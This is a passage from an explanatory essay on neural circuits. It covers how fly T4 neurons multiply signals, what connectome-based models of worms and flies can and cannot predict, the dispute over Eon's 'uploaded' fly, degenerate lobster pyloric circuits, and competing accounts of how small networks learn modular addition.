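where A, B and C are the three points in the order that preferred motion reaches them, and c is a constant. The multiplication and the division together make the detector more selective than either would alone.

Flies also use information that a correlator doesn't. Natural scenes have a few very bright points and many slightly dark ones, so their motion creates patterns of brightness across three points in space and time, and these patterns depend on the direction of motion. Clark and Fitzgerald report that flies, fish, monkeys and humans all treat such patterns as motion. A correlator multiplies only two signals at a time, so its average output doesn't depend on them.

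### How one neuron multiplies

The formula does not specify how a cell could multiply. *A biophysical mechanism for preferred direction enhancement in fly motion vision* proposed that T4 does it by combining excitation with a release from inhibition. Mi9 is active in the dark and releases glutamate, which opens chloride channels in T4. Current leaks out through these channels, so excitation has little effect on T4's voltage. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction switches Mi9 off just before it activates Mi1 and Tm3. The channels close, so excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 has a much larger effect.

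If inhibition holds T4 near its resting voltage, the rise in voltage is roughly

V = E × e / (e + i + k)

where e and i measure how many excitatory and inhibitory channels are open, k is a constant leak, and E is the largest possible rise, about 50 millivolts here. With k = 1:

| Inhibition i | Excitation e | Rise in voltage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 mV |
| 0 | 0 | 0 mV |
| 3 | 1 | 10 mV |
| 0 | 1 | 25 mV |

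Removing inhibition has no effect by itself, but it more than doubles the effect of excitation. The response is therefore large only when both events coincide, as the detector requires, although the operation is not exact multiplication.

Groschner, Malis and colleagues (2022), in *A biophysical account of multiplication by a single neuron*, tested the proposal by recording the voltages of T4 and five of its input types in living flies. They confirmed that light switches Mi9 off. Puffing glutamate onto T4 lowered its electrical resistance by 25%, so current leaked out more easily. When a bright edge moved in the preferred direction, T4's resistance rose by about 47% just before its voltage rose. The resistance did not rise for dark edges or for motion in the opposite direction. A simulation that used the recorded inputs reproduced T4's voltage fairly well, although it left out cells that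 supply about 15% of T4's inputs.

The team then prevented T4 from making the chloride channel. The cell's resistance stayed high, and its tuning became broader. For motion 60 degrees away from the preferred direction, a normal T4 cell gave 73% of its strongest response, while a cell without the channel gave 90%. In a separate experiment, flies without the channel in T4 and T5 turned too much in response to bright edges but not dark ones. They also failed to keep a dark bar in front of them as they walked, which normal flies did easily.

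Earlier experiments had appeared to contradict the mechanism, because removing the channel slightly strengthened the flies' turning instead of weakening it. Groschner and colleagues explain that without the channel, T4's sensitivity is no longer controlled and stays high, which makes the turning stronger. A researcher who looked only for a weaker response would have concluded that the channel was unimportant.

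### Why it worked

The fly researchers began with a theory that made precise predictions about the fly's behaviour, including its errors. Jonas and Kording thought that with such a theory they would have known what to look for in their chip. The fly researchers knew to look for at least two inputs from different places, a difference in timing, and a nonlinear interaction. Borst and colleagues note that any circuit for detecting direction needs all three. The theory remained useful even though many of its details were wrong. *Nonlinear circuits for naturalistic visual motion estimation* credits it with first prompting the experiments, whose results were often unexpected.

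The fly's anatomy also helped, because its visual system repeats much the same circuit in hundreds of columns. A wiring diagram of seven columns could therefore stand for the rest, and researchers could combine recordings from different columns and flies. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) used the same repetition to build a trained model with only 734 free parameters. The repetition is not perfect. *Eye structure shapes neuron function in Drosophila motion vision* shows that the directions T4 cells prefer shift across the visual field with the layout of the eye's facets.

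Genetic tools gave researchers access to the same cell type in every fly, so one team could record from a cell type that another had silenced or mapped. None of these methods would have been enough alone. The wiring diagram showed where Mi9 connects, but researchers needed recordings to learn that light switches it off, and experiments on the chloride channel to learn how it affects T4.

Interpretability researchers have even better access to artificial networks, and image classifiers such as InceptionV1 also repeat the same units across the image. But researchers usually lack an equation that predicts the network's behaviour, including its mistakes, before they look inside.

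### What is still disputed

Researchers disagree about where the amplification happens. Haag and colleagues measured calcium, which controls how much transmitter a neuron releases. Borst and colleagues cite two 2018 studies that measured voltage and found no amplification, one of which also found no suppression. T4 might simply add its inputs and amplify the result when its voltage lets calcium in. The rise in resistance that Groschner and colleagues measured is good evidence for amplification in T4's voltage, at least for smoothly moving edges, but it does not rule out a further contribution from calcium.

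Nobody knows why T4 and T5 each have at least seven or eight types of input when three seem to be enough. Blocking Mi1 almost abolished responses to bright edges, and blocking Tm3 mainly affected responses to fast ones. But blocking Mi9 or Mi4 had no reported effect on the flies' directional behaviour, although both are key parts of the proposed detector. Borst and colleagues warn that the block may have failed, or the stimulus may not have required the cell. The inputs also connect extensively with one another, so blocking one can change what the others do.

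The diagram of forward signals from the eye to T4 and T5 is also incomplete. Henning, Ketkar and colleagues (2026), in *Inhibitory columnar feedback neurons are involved in motion processing in Drosophila*, studied C2 and C3, two inhibitory cell types that send signals back to earlier stages. Blocking either type made T4 less selective for direction, and blocking both had a larger effect on T4 and T5. This may explain why drugs that block this kind of inhibition throughout the visual system abolish direction selectivity, while removing the main receptor for it from T5 has little effect. Flies without working C2 cells still turned the right way, but when two bright edges followed each other quickly, they made one long turn instead of two.

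T5 has no suitable inhibitory input to switch off, so it cannot multiply as T4 does. *Distribution and voltage dependence of ion channels shape single-neuron computations* (Vieira, Deistler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that T5 instead uses sodium channels in its axon. Such channels normally open when the voltage rises and soon shut off. In cultured cells, however, some channels of the type found in T5 stayed open between about −60 and −30 millivolts. In a detailed simulation of T5, the resulting current sharpened the cell's tuning and amplified excitatory inputs that arrived together. Making the channels shut off at voltages 15 millivolts lower removed most of the amplification. A wiring diagram cannot reveal this mechanism because it doesn't show which channels a cell has or how they behave. To test the mechanism directly, researchers would have to alter the channels in living T5 cells.

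## Wiring diagrams and the models built on them

Besides leaving out ion channels, a connectome doesn't show how strongly a synapse acts, how quickly a neuron responds, or how much input the neuron needs before it sends a signal.

These details can determine what a circuit does. Suppose two neurons, L and R, respond to light at neighbouring points, and both connect to a third neuron that responds only when their signals arrive together. Circuits with this same wiring diagram can behave differently depending on the speeds of L and R. If L is slower, the third neuron responds to a pulse of light moving from L to R. If R is slower, it responds to motion in the opposite direction. If both are equally fast, it has no preferred direction.

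### What the maps contain

The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a wiring diagram of them for decades. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of a female fruit fly, with 139,255 neurons of more than 8,400 types. Software detected about 130 million synapses, of which 54.5 million link two traced neurons. The map of a male fly that the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced in September 2026 contains more neurons, about 166,700, partly because it includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

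Each of these fly maps comes from a single animal. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that the strong connections largely agreed with those in an earlier map of part of another fly's brain, so a map of one fly is useful for studying others. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, is an exception, because its main neurons vary a lot between animals. Most neurons are also similar in males and females. Just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain exist only in males or differ between the sexes, although 12% have different wiring.

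Researchers have to infer whether a connection excites or inhibits. For the fly, they rely on software that predicts which transmitter each neuron releases. This inference can be wrong. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two worm neurons, AFD and AIY. They have the molecules needed for AFD to inhibit AIY with the transmitter glutamate, but AFD excites AIY because it also releases a neuropeptide, a small protein-like signalling molecule.

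Some signals bypass the mapped synapses. Electrical synapses pass current directly from cell to cell. The worm's diagram includes them, but the map of the female fly brain counts only chemical synapses. Neuropeptides can drift to cells that have no synapse with the neuron that released them. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* is a draft map of this "wireless" signalling, based on which neurons make each peptide and which have a receptor for it. The network is dense. Neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons and synapses behave, can also make the same wiring work differently.

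### How signals spread through the worm

Randi and colleagues measured how much these omissions matter. They held 113 worms still, stimulated one neuron with light every 30 seconds, and filmed the calcium activity of the other neurons in the head. Across all the worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, or 6%, stimulating one neuron changed the other's activity reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

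Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, but many directly connected pairs passed a separate test for having no effect. Signals can also travel through other neurons, so the researchers simulated the whole network to predict these effects from the wiring. They set the strength of each connection from its synapses and its sign from gene expression, then stimulated the same neurons in the simulation.

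Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. But across all the pairs, the explained variance was below zero, so predicting the same average response for every pair would have been more accurate. A map based on the measured responses also predicted the worms' spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

The researchers fitted the connection strengths and signs to the measurements without adding any connections. The agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs were only part of the problem. The researchers also tested mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides and some other wireless signals normally. Predictions from the wiring were more accurate for these worms than for normal ones, which suggests that wireless signals explain part of the mismatch. But the predictions were still poor, so something else must be missing too, possibly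 a property of the neurons that the simulation simplifies. The worms were also less active than normal, and the response of the same pair of neurons often varied between trials and animals.

### Simulating a fly brain from its wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, had more success with a simulation of about 127,400 neurons from the female fly brain. All the neurons follow the same simple rule. A neuron's voltage rests at −52 millivolts, changes when spikes arrive from other neurons, and then drifts back. If it reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. Each connection has a strength of

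strength = ± number of synapses × 0.275 millivolts

with a plus sign for excitation and a minus sign for inhibition. The 0.275 is the model's only free parameter, and the other constants come from earlier experiments and models. A neuron responds slowly, so its voltage changes by less than the full strength of the connection. With the model's constants, a spike that arrives through 100 excitatory synapses raises the voltage by about 4 millivolts at most. The neuron needs 7 to fire, so two such spikes have to arrive close together.

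The researchers activated the neurons that detect sugar, and MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the fly's feeding tube (the proboscis), responded strongly in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths as a null model, MN9 responded strongly in only one of 100 simulations, which shows that the result depends on the real wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 cell types, one at a time, in living flies:

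| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted lifting | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no lifting | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%, but always predicting "no lifting" would have been right about 92 of them, or 87%. The model's positive predictions are better evidence of its accuracy, because 10 of the 11 were correct. Across all 164 predictions that the researchers tested, 91% were right, or 84% excluding this experiment.

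Some of the successful predictions would have been hard to make just by looking at the diagram. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna, JO-CE and JO-F, make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same neuron in a grooming circuit. The model predicted that JO-CE would activate this neuron strongly and JO-F would not, and calcium imaging confirmed this. In the simulation, three inhibitory neurons cancel the signal from JO-F, though the researchers had not tested this explanation in flies. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons previously linked to attraction to salt would discourage feeding. In living flies, activating them suppressed the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as predicted.

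The failures mostly involved inhibition and neuropeptides. Neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which may lift the proboscis by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. It also missed Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides.

Shiu and colleagues also gave their model an easier test than the one used for the worm simulation. They mostly asked whether activating certain neurons would make others fire at all, in circuits with well-defined inputs and outputs, and they did not expect the model to get exact firing rates right. Randi and colleagues compared the sizes of responses across the worm's whole head. The fly model's results therefore do not show that wiring predicts activity better in flies than in worms.

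### Training a connectome to see motion

Lappalainen and colleagues tried to infer the missing properties of neurons and synapses from the circuit's task. If the fly's motion pathways detect motion, their neurons and synapses must have values that make this possible. So the team built a network with the real wiring and trained the unknown values.

The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, arranged in 721 columns, and 1,513,231 connections. The researchers combined several partial maps and assumed that the wiring repeats exactly from column to column. Neurons of the same type share a resting voltage and a time constant, which sets how quickly they respond. The strength of a connection is

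strength = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

where the strength per synapse is the same for all connections from one type to another. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell are therefore exactly twice as strong as five. But the connectome does not show how five synapses from Mi1 compare with five from Tm3, so training has to determine this. In total there are 734 unknown values, two for each cell type and about 600 synapse strengths. Without the connectome, there would have been more than a million.

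The team trained the network on videos, adjusting these values so that a second network could read the optic flow (the direction and speed of motion at each point in the image) from the neurons' activity. The second network received the activity at only one moment at a time, so the fly network had to make the comparison over time itself. The team used no recordings of real neurons in training.

They trained 50 versions of the model, focused on the ten that performed the task best, and compared them with recordings from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had shown whether each of 32 cell types responds more strongly to brightening or darkening. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 cells respond more strongly to motion in a particular direction and that their main inputs don't.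 The models suggested that five other cell types might be direction-selective too. One of these, TmY3, receives no input from known motion detectors, so it may belong to a separate motion pathway.

The team then removed some of the information to see which predictions depended on it:

| What the model had | Brightening or darkening | Whether a cell prefers a direction | Which direction |
|---|---|---|---|
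| All wiring data and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| All wiring data, but random values instead of training | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Training, but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |
| Training, but only the connections between cell types | Poor | Poor | Poor |

A cell's preference for brightening or darkening follows almost entirely from the wiring and the signs of the connections. The model also needs training and synapse counts to predict which direction of motion the cell prefers.

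Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the model works like the fly. The model's neurons only add up their inputs, so its T4 cells cannot use the change in electrical resistance that helps real T4 cells multiply signals. The simulated cells detect direction mainly through the timing of inhibition, yet their tuning is largely correct.

### One wiring diagram, three kinds of T4c cell

All 50 models had the same wiring and the same task, but they did not all find the same solution. T4c is the subtype of T4 that responds to upward motion in real flies. When the researchers grouped the models by how their T4c cells responded to natural videos, they found three clusters:

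| Direction that T4c prefers | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Up (correct) | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The models with downward-preferring cells could still do the task because the team trained the second network along with the first, so the second network could learn to treat T4c activity as a sign of downward motion.

The correct cluster had the lowest error, but only by 0.4% and 1.1%. Across the 50 models, those with lower error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity (correlation 0.60). Task performance is therefore a useful guide to which model is right, but a researcher without recordings of T4c would have had little reason to trust such a small difference.

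The two clusters of models whose T4c cells preferred opposite directions also differed in Mi4 and Mi9, the cells on either side of T4's central inputs. Real Mi4 cells respond to brightening and real Mi9 cells to darkening, but these responses were swapped in the models whose T4c cells preferred downward motion. Knowing that real T4c cells prefer upward motion is therefore enough to select the models that are also right about Mi4 and Mi9.

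### Sparse wiring, known strengths and a few recordings

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked because the fly's wiring is sparse, meaning that most pairs of neurons have no connection. With fewer connections, there are fewer unknown strengths and so fewer ways to perform the task. They tested this on artificial networks that classify handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task, and compared the responses of corresponding neurons.

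The median correlation between the original and the copy was 0.85 when the networks had 10% of all possible connections, and 0.38 when they had 80%. But if the copy received a noisy estimate of each connection's strength, the correlation stayed above 0.9 at every density. The model of the fly's visual system falls between having no strength estimates and having one for every connection, because synapse counts give only the relative strengths of connections between the same two cell types.

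The fly's brain is sparse. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 2,701,601 connections among its 139,255 neurons, or about one in 7,200 of those possible, after a threshold excludes the weakest. But a real brain is harder to copy than the digit networks, which had no feedback loops and whose units the researchers could reproduce exactly. In the worm, knowing the connections and fitting their strengths was not enough to produce a copy.

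Neuroscientists can also make up for unknown values by recording some of the neurons. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied how many recordings this takes. They used a "teacher" network in place of a brain and gave a "student" network the same connectome, but not the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its input. They trained the student to reproduce the activity of some of the teacher's neurons, then checked whether it could predict the rest. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls a larva's movements and the other from the system that tracks an adult fly's heading.

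*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* reports that the connectome alone often did not determine a network's activity, even when the network performed a specific task. Adding recordings from a few neurons was enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance. The number of neurons required depended on the dimensionality of the activity, not on the size of the network. Without the connectome, the model could not predict the activity of the unrecorded neurons.

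A simplified network shows why size need not matter. Suppose that all neurons respond to one shared signal s. Neuron 1 receives s with a known weight m₁, multiplies it by an unknown gain g₁, and contributes the result to the next value of s with a known weight n₁. The other neurons do the same with their own values, so

next s = (m₁g₁n₁ + m₂g₂n₂ + …) × s

Even a thousand unknown gains affect the signal only through the sum in brackets. If one recorded neuron's activity halves at every step, the sum must be 0.5, and every other neuron's activity must also halve at every step. The recording therefore shows how the other neurons' responses change over time, but not how large they are. Activity with more dimensions involves more such sums, so determining them takes more recordings.

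The theory can also indicate which neurons are most worth recording. But it assumes that the connectome includes all the connections and that only the properties of the neurons are unknown. This appears to be false for the worm, whose neurons also communicate without synapses. Richer behaviour can also involve more dimensions, so predicting it may take more recordings than predicting a simple movement.

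### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 a San Francisco company called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself, and ate. The company announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* spread the claim. A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explained how the system works.

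The virtual fly's brain is the model by Shiu and colleagues, whose first author, Philip Shiu, is now Eon's head of engineering. When the fly touches sugar or gathers dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons and runs the brain for 15 milliseconds. It then reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body and number more than 1,000 in a real fly. One type sets the forward speed, for example, and two others steer.

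The brain model sends commands to separate controllers, which move the legs and had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. It also added the visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues, but Eon Systems described its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on the fly's behaviour. The company also said the work does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

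Critics objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model can already balance, walk and groom, so it can hide the brain model's failures. Even random signals could trigger movements that look like a fly's. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, also thinks the virtual world may be so simple that there is only one sensible thing to do at any moment. It wants researchers to compare activity in an emulation with activity in a real fly's brain.

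Srinivas Turaga, a co-author of the visual model, made a similar point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that nobody could tell whether Eon's model was better because the company had not published the details. Shiu partly agreed. He said the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model instead.

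Eon also compares its approach to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. This reasonably defends using the system to study how the brain chooses between actions. It does not support the claim of an upload, because the controllers produced the lifelike leg movements in the video. Researchers can produce such movements without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a virtual fly that walks and flies realistically, controlled by an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

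### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made the same point in *The digital sphinx* by connecting a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a model of a fly's body. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained a separate network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. It learned by trial and error, with the goal of matching the recorded movements of real flies.

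The result walked realistically, with the right joint angles and leg coordination. But worms have no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues therefore consider the model scientifically meaningless. They never changed the worm's connections, so all the learning took place in the added network. They argue that an accurate brain in an accurate body would be just as meaningless if the link between the two were wrong.

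Reviewers for the journal eLife found the basic point convincing but wanted more evidence. The team had suggested that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's brain just as well, but had not tried it. One reviewer thought the model might not be entirely meaningless, because worms also move rhythmically and their circuits might supply a rhythm that the added network adapts to walking. The team attributes the rhythm in the worm's neurons to signals from the moving legs, but without comparing the model to one with a shuffled connectome, we can't tell whether the worm's wiring contributes anything. The same reviewer suspected that the result would be harder to repeat with other behaviours, such as navigating by sight.

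The sphinx shows that realistic walking is very weak evidence for the brain model behind it, but not that the brain model in Eon's fly is useless. Eon read commands from neurons with known roles in steering, walking and feeding, whereas the sphinx's added network could use the worm's neurons in any way that worked.

### When success is evidence for the wiring

A model's success supports its wiring diagram only if the model would probably have failed with different wiring. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should check whether a randomly connected connectome could produce the same behaviour. The feeding simulation by Shiu and colleagues passed a test of this kind, because sugar hardly ever activated MN9 after they shuffled the connection strengths.

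Learning to detect motion seems to depend much less on the wiring. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) trained the fly's visual network and a randomly wired version to report the direction of a moving edge. The real wiring had no advantage when both networks started from the same untrained values. When both started from values already trained for the real wiring, its error after five training steps was 0.514, compared with 0.698 for the random wiring.

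Dhiman also tested a stricter null model, in which every neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but some connections led to different partners. The errors were again almost identical, at 0.516 for the real wiring and 0.517 for the altered versions. However, the swaps changed at most a third of the connections, so the altered wiring was still quite similar to the original. The experiment also covered only the first five to ten steps of training, so the real wiring might have an advantage later.

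These results do not contradict Lappalainen and colleagues, whose main evidence was that their models predicted the activity of particular neurons. Those predictions got worse when the team removed information about the wiring. A network with the wrong wiring may learn to detect motion just as quickly, but there is no reason to expect its T4 cells to respond like a fly's.

One of the eLife reviewers asked how the sphinx's makers could have discovered that their model was wrong if they had not built it that way. They could not have discovered it from the model's walking, but they could have compared the activity of individual neurons with recordings, or silenced neurons in the model and checked whether silencing the same neurons in an animal had the same effect.

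Researchers may also be able to replace some of the trained parts with real wiring. In a fly, circuits in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and the male connectome includes the cord and its links to the brain. But Brunton and colleagues point out that researchers still have to identify thousands of sensory and motor neurons before they can correctly connect a fly's nervous system to a model of its body.

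## Many circuits, one behaviour: the crustacean stomatogastric ganglion

Researchers had a wiring diagram of a small circuit in crabs and lobsters decades before anyone mapped a fly's brain, but that diagram also left out much of what they needed to know. The circuit, the stomatogastric ganglion, is a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. It keeps working in a dish, and researchers can find the same neurons in every animal. It produces a slow gastric mill rhythm, which moves the teeth inside the stomach, and a faster pyloric rhythm, which repeats about every 1.5 seconds in the lobster *Homarus americanus*.

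A neuron called AB sets the pace of the pyloric rhythm. It fires bursts of spikes without needing input from other neurons, and two PD neurons fire with it because electrical synapses join them. Each burst inhibits the single LP neuron and the five to eight PY neurons. When the inhibition ends, these neurons rebound and fire their own bursts, first LP and then PY, until the next pacemaker burst silences them. The neurons therefore always fire in the order PD, LP, PY, although all the chemical synapses between them are inhibitory.

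LP recovers before PY because of the ion channels in each neuron and the strength and speed of the synapses, so the diagram alone does not explain the order. If these properties were different, the same wiring could make PY fire first, or leave one neuron silent while another fires without pause.

### Twenty million model circuits

Neuroscientists often assumed that these values had to be just right, and treated differences between animals as noise. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, tested this assumption with a model of three cells, one for AB and PD together, one for LP and one for PY. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with different amounts of eight types of channel. Each of the seven synapses could have one of five strengths, from zero to strong enough to practically fix the receiving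 cell's voltage. The three synapses onto PY had a sixth option. The researchers simulated every combination:

5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000 circuits

In 4,047,375 of the circuits (20%), the cells fired in the right order. The researchers then compared these circuits' rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total), every measure was within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

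These successful circuits had very little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Only the synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, as it is in real animals. The five pacemakers differed fourfold in their sodium conductance (how easily sodium current can flow through the cell's membrane) and fivefold in one potassium conductance, yet on their own they all burst once every 1.46 to 1.64 seconds. Tighter criteria did not remove this variety. Prinz and colleagues picked a fast, a medium and a slow circuit and, for each, kept only the circuits within 10% of it on all 15 measures. This left 534, 633 and 207 circuits, in which most synapses still covered the full range.

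Almost 98% of the circuits failed the stricter test, so the values matter, but mainly in combination. For example, the pacemaker inhibits both LP and PY, each through a fast and a slow synapse. In the successful circuits, LP tended to have a strong fast synapse and a weak slow one, while PY usually had a strong slow one, which lets LP recover before PY.

The simulations show which circuits could produce the rhythm, but not which ones lobsters have. The model also leaves out two types of neuron and treats each cell as a single compartment. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether a database of models is suitable for measuring how much real circuits vary. But the basic result does not depend on this one model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simpler model circuits with similar timing,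 in which seven of the 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of their permitted range.

### Averages and hidden differences

Prinz and colleagues cite measurements showing that real neurons vary too. The density of a given type of channel in the same identified neuron differed severalfold between animals. This is good evidence that single cells differ, but it does not show that whole circuits differ as much as the models do.

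Such variation makes averages misleading. Suppose that a circuit works if the product of two conductances, a and b, is between 3 and 5:

| Circuit | a | b | a × b | a × b after a rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Animal 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Average of the two | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 8.75 |

Both animals have working circuits, but a model built from their average conductances fails. Jorge Golowasch, Eve Marder and colleagues described this problem in a 2002 paper, *Failure of averaging in the construction of a conductance-based neuron model*. To avoid it, researchers would have to measure all the conductances in the same animal.

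The two circuits behave identically until a stress raises a by 1, as in the last column, after which only the second still works. Warming could have this kind of effect because it changes different channels and synapses by different amounts. Two crabs with the same rhythm in cool water might therefore respond differently to warm water.

Researchers can also use disturbances to find such differences. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes how to infer the strength of connections in an oscillating network by injecting current and measuring how the neurons' timing shifts. Some disturbances reveal more than others. In simulations of pyloric circuits, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* found that changing the neurons' own channels disrupted the rhythm more easily than changing the synapses did. *Training deep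 neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics* describes a way to map which combinations of 31 conductances are consistent with recordings, instead of testing a fixed list of values as Prinz and colleagues did.

### One circuit, many rhythms

The pyloric circuit can also produce different patterns within a single animal, depending on which neuromodulators act on it, although its wiring stays the same. Prinz and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which dopamine shifted when neurons fired in the cycle by changing a potassium current. This current delays a neuron's rebound from inhibition, so a neuron with less of it rebounds sooner.

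Some neurons can switch circuits, firing in time with the pyloric rhythm under some conditions and with the gastric mill rhythm under others. The wiring diagram therefore cannot show which neurons belong to the pyloric circuit at a given moment.

Neuromodulators may also limit how much circuits can vary. An animal's circuit must work under all the neuromodulators it normally encounters, but Prinz and colleagues tested their models under only one condition. They acknowledged that requiring the models to work under all of these conditions could reduce the number of successful circuits and narrow the range of their conductances.

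### Predicting currents that nobody measured

Even when researchers study one circuit in one state, they may not be able to tell what is happening inside it. Burghi, Schapiro and colleagues examined this problem in *Quantitative prediction of intracellular dynamics and synaptic currents* (2025), using two living neurons from a crab's stomatogastric ganglion. A computer measured each neuron's voltage and injected into the other the current that an inhibitory synapse would have produced. With these artificial synapses and another artificial current in each cell, the two neurons took turns firing bursts. The researchers knew the exact synaptic currents because they had programmed the synapses.

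They trained a model on about 165 seconds of voltages and injected noise, without giving it the synaptic currents, and tested it on another 27 seconds. The match between predicted and real spikes, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 with a fast training method and 0.80 with a slower one. Both versions also predicted the size and timing of the synaptic currents well, but got the shape of one of the two currents wrong.

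The voltage alone does not determine this shape, because it depends only on the total current. If a neuron's own channels carry 3 units and its synapse carries 2, a model with 4 and 1 predicts the same voltage. The researchers therefore made the model calculate the synaptic current as real synapses do:

synaptic current = conductance × (voltage − reversal potential)

The reversal potential, the voltage at which the current changes direction, was set to its known value. With the fast training method, this model scored about 0.75 on voltage. It predicted the shape of the first current accurately and made only a small error in the second. The model that predicted voltage most accurately therefore did not give the best account of the synapses.

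Prinz and colleagues' simulations show that many different networks can produce the same behaviour. Neuromodulators can make one network produce several behaviours. Burghi and colleagues show that several explanations can fit the same data from one network in one state. These are separate claims, and each has a counterpart in artificial networks.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59 to find out whether different networks learn the same algorithm. The numbers wrap round to 0 after 58, as the hours on a clock start again after 12. Many of the networks arranged the numbers in circles, and Zhong and colleagues described two ways a network could then add them.

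The Clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. A network that represents numbers as points has to multiply their coordinates to add their angles, and attention makes this possible.

The Pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies on a line through the centre of the clock at half the total angle. For 10 and 3, the line runs from 15° to 195°, and doubling either angle gives 30° again. The algorithm needs only averages and absolute values, which simple units can compute. But the midpoint of two opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, is the centre itself, which lies on every such line. A Pizza network should therefore become less certain as the two numbers get closer to being opposite.

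Networks whose attention could not vary with the input showed this pattern. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one of these networks to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. Networks with normal attention seemed to use the Clock algorithm.

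Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They compared hundreds of trained networks and found that first-layer activity formed the same disc of midpoints in supposed Clock networks as in Pizza networks. They found this disc even in a Clock network that Zhong's group had released. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks.

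McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two algorithms Zhong's group described are versions of a single strategy. Each group of units narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network outputs the number that best fits all the sets. In the same way, a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10. The networks' sets are less exact, because each contains numbers that are close together on one of the circles.

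Part of the dispute is about what the networks' first layers do, and measurements can settle that. The rest is about how much detail counts as part of an algorithm. In Marr's terms, Prinz and colleagues' circuits have different implementations but mostly share an algorithm, in which a pacemaker inhibits two cells that rebound at different speeds. Their result does not show that lobsters use hundreds of thousands of different mechanisms.

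### Counting the explanations of one network

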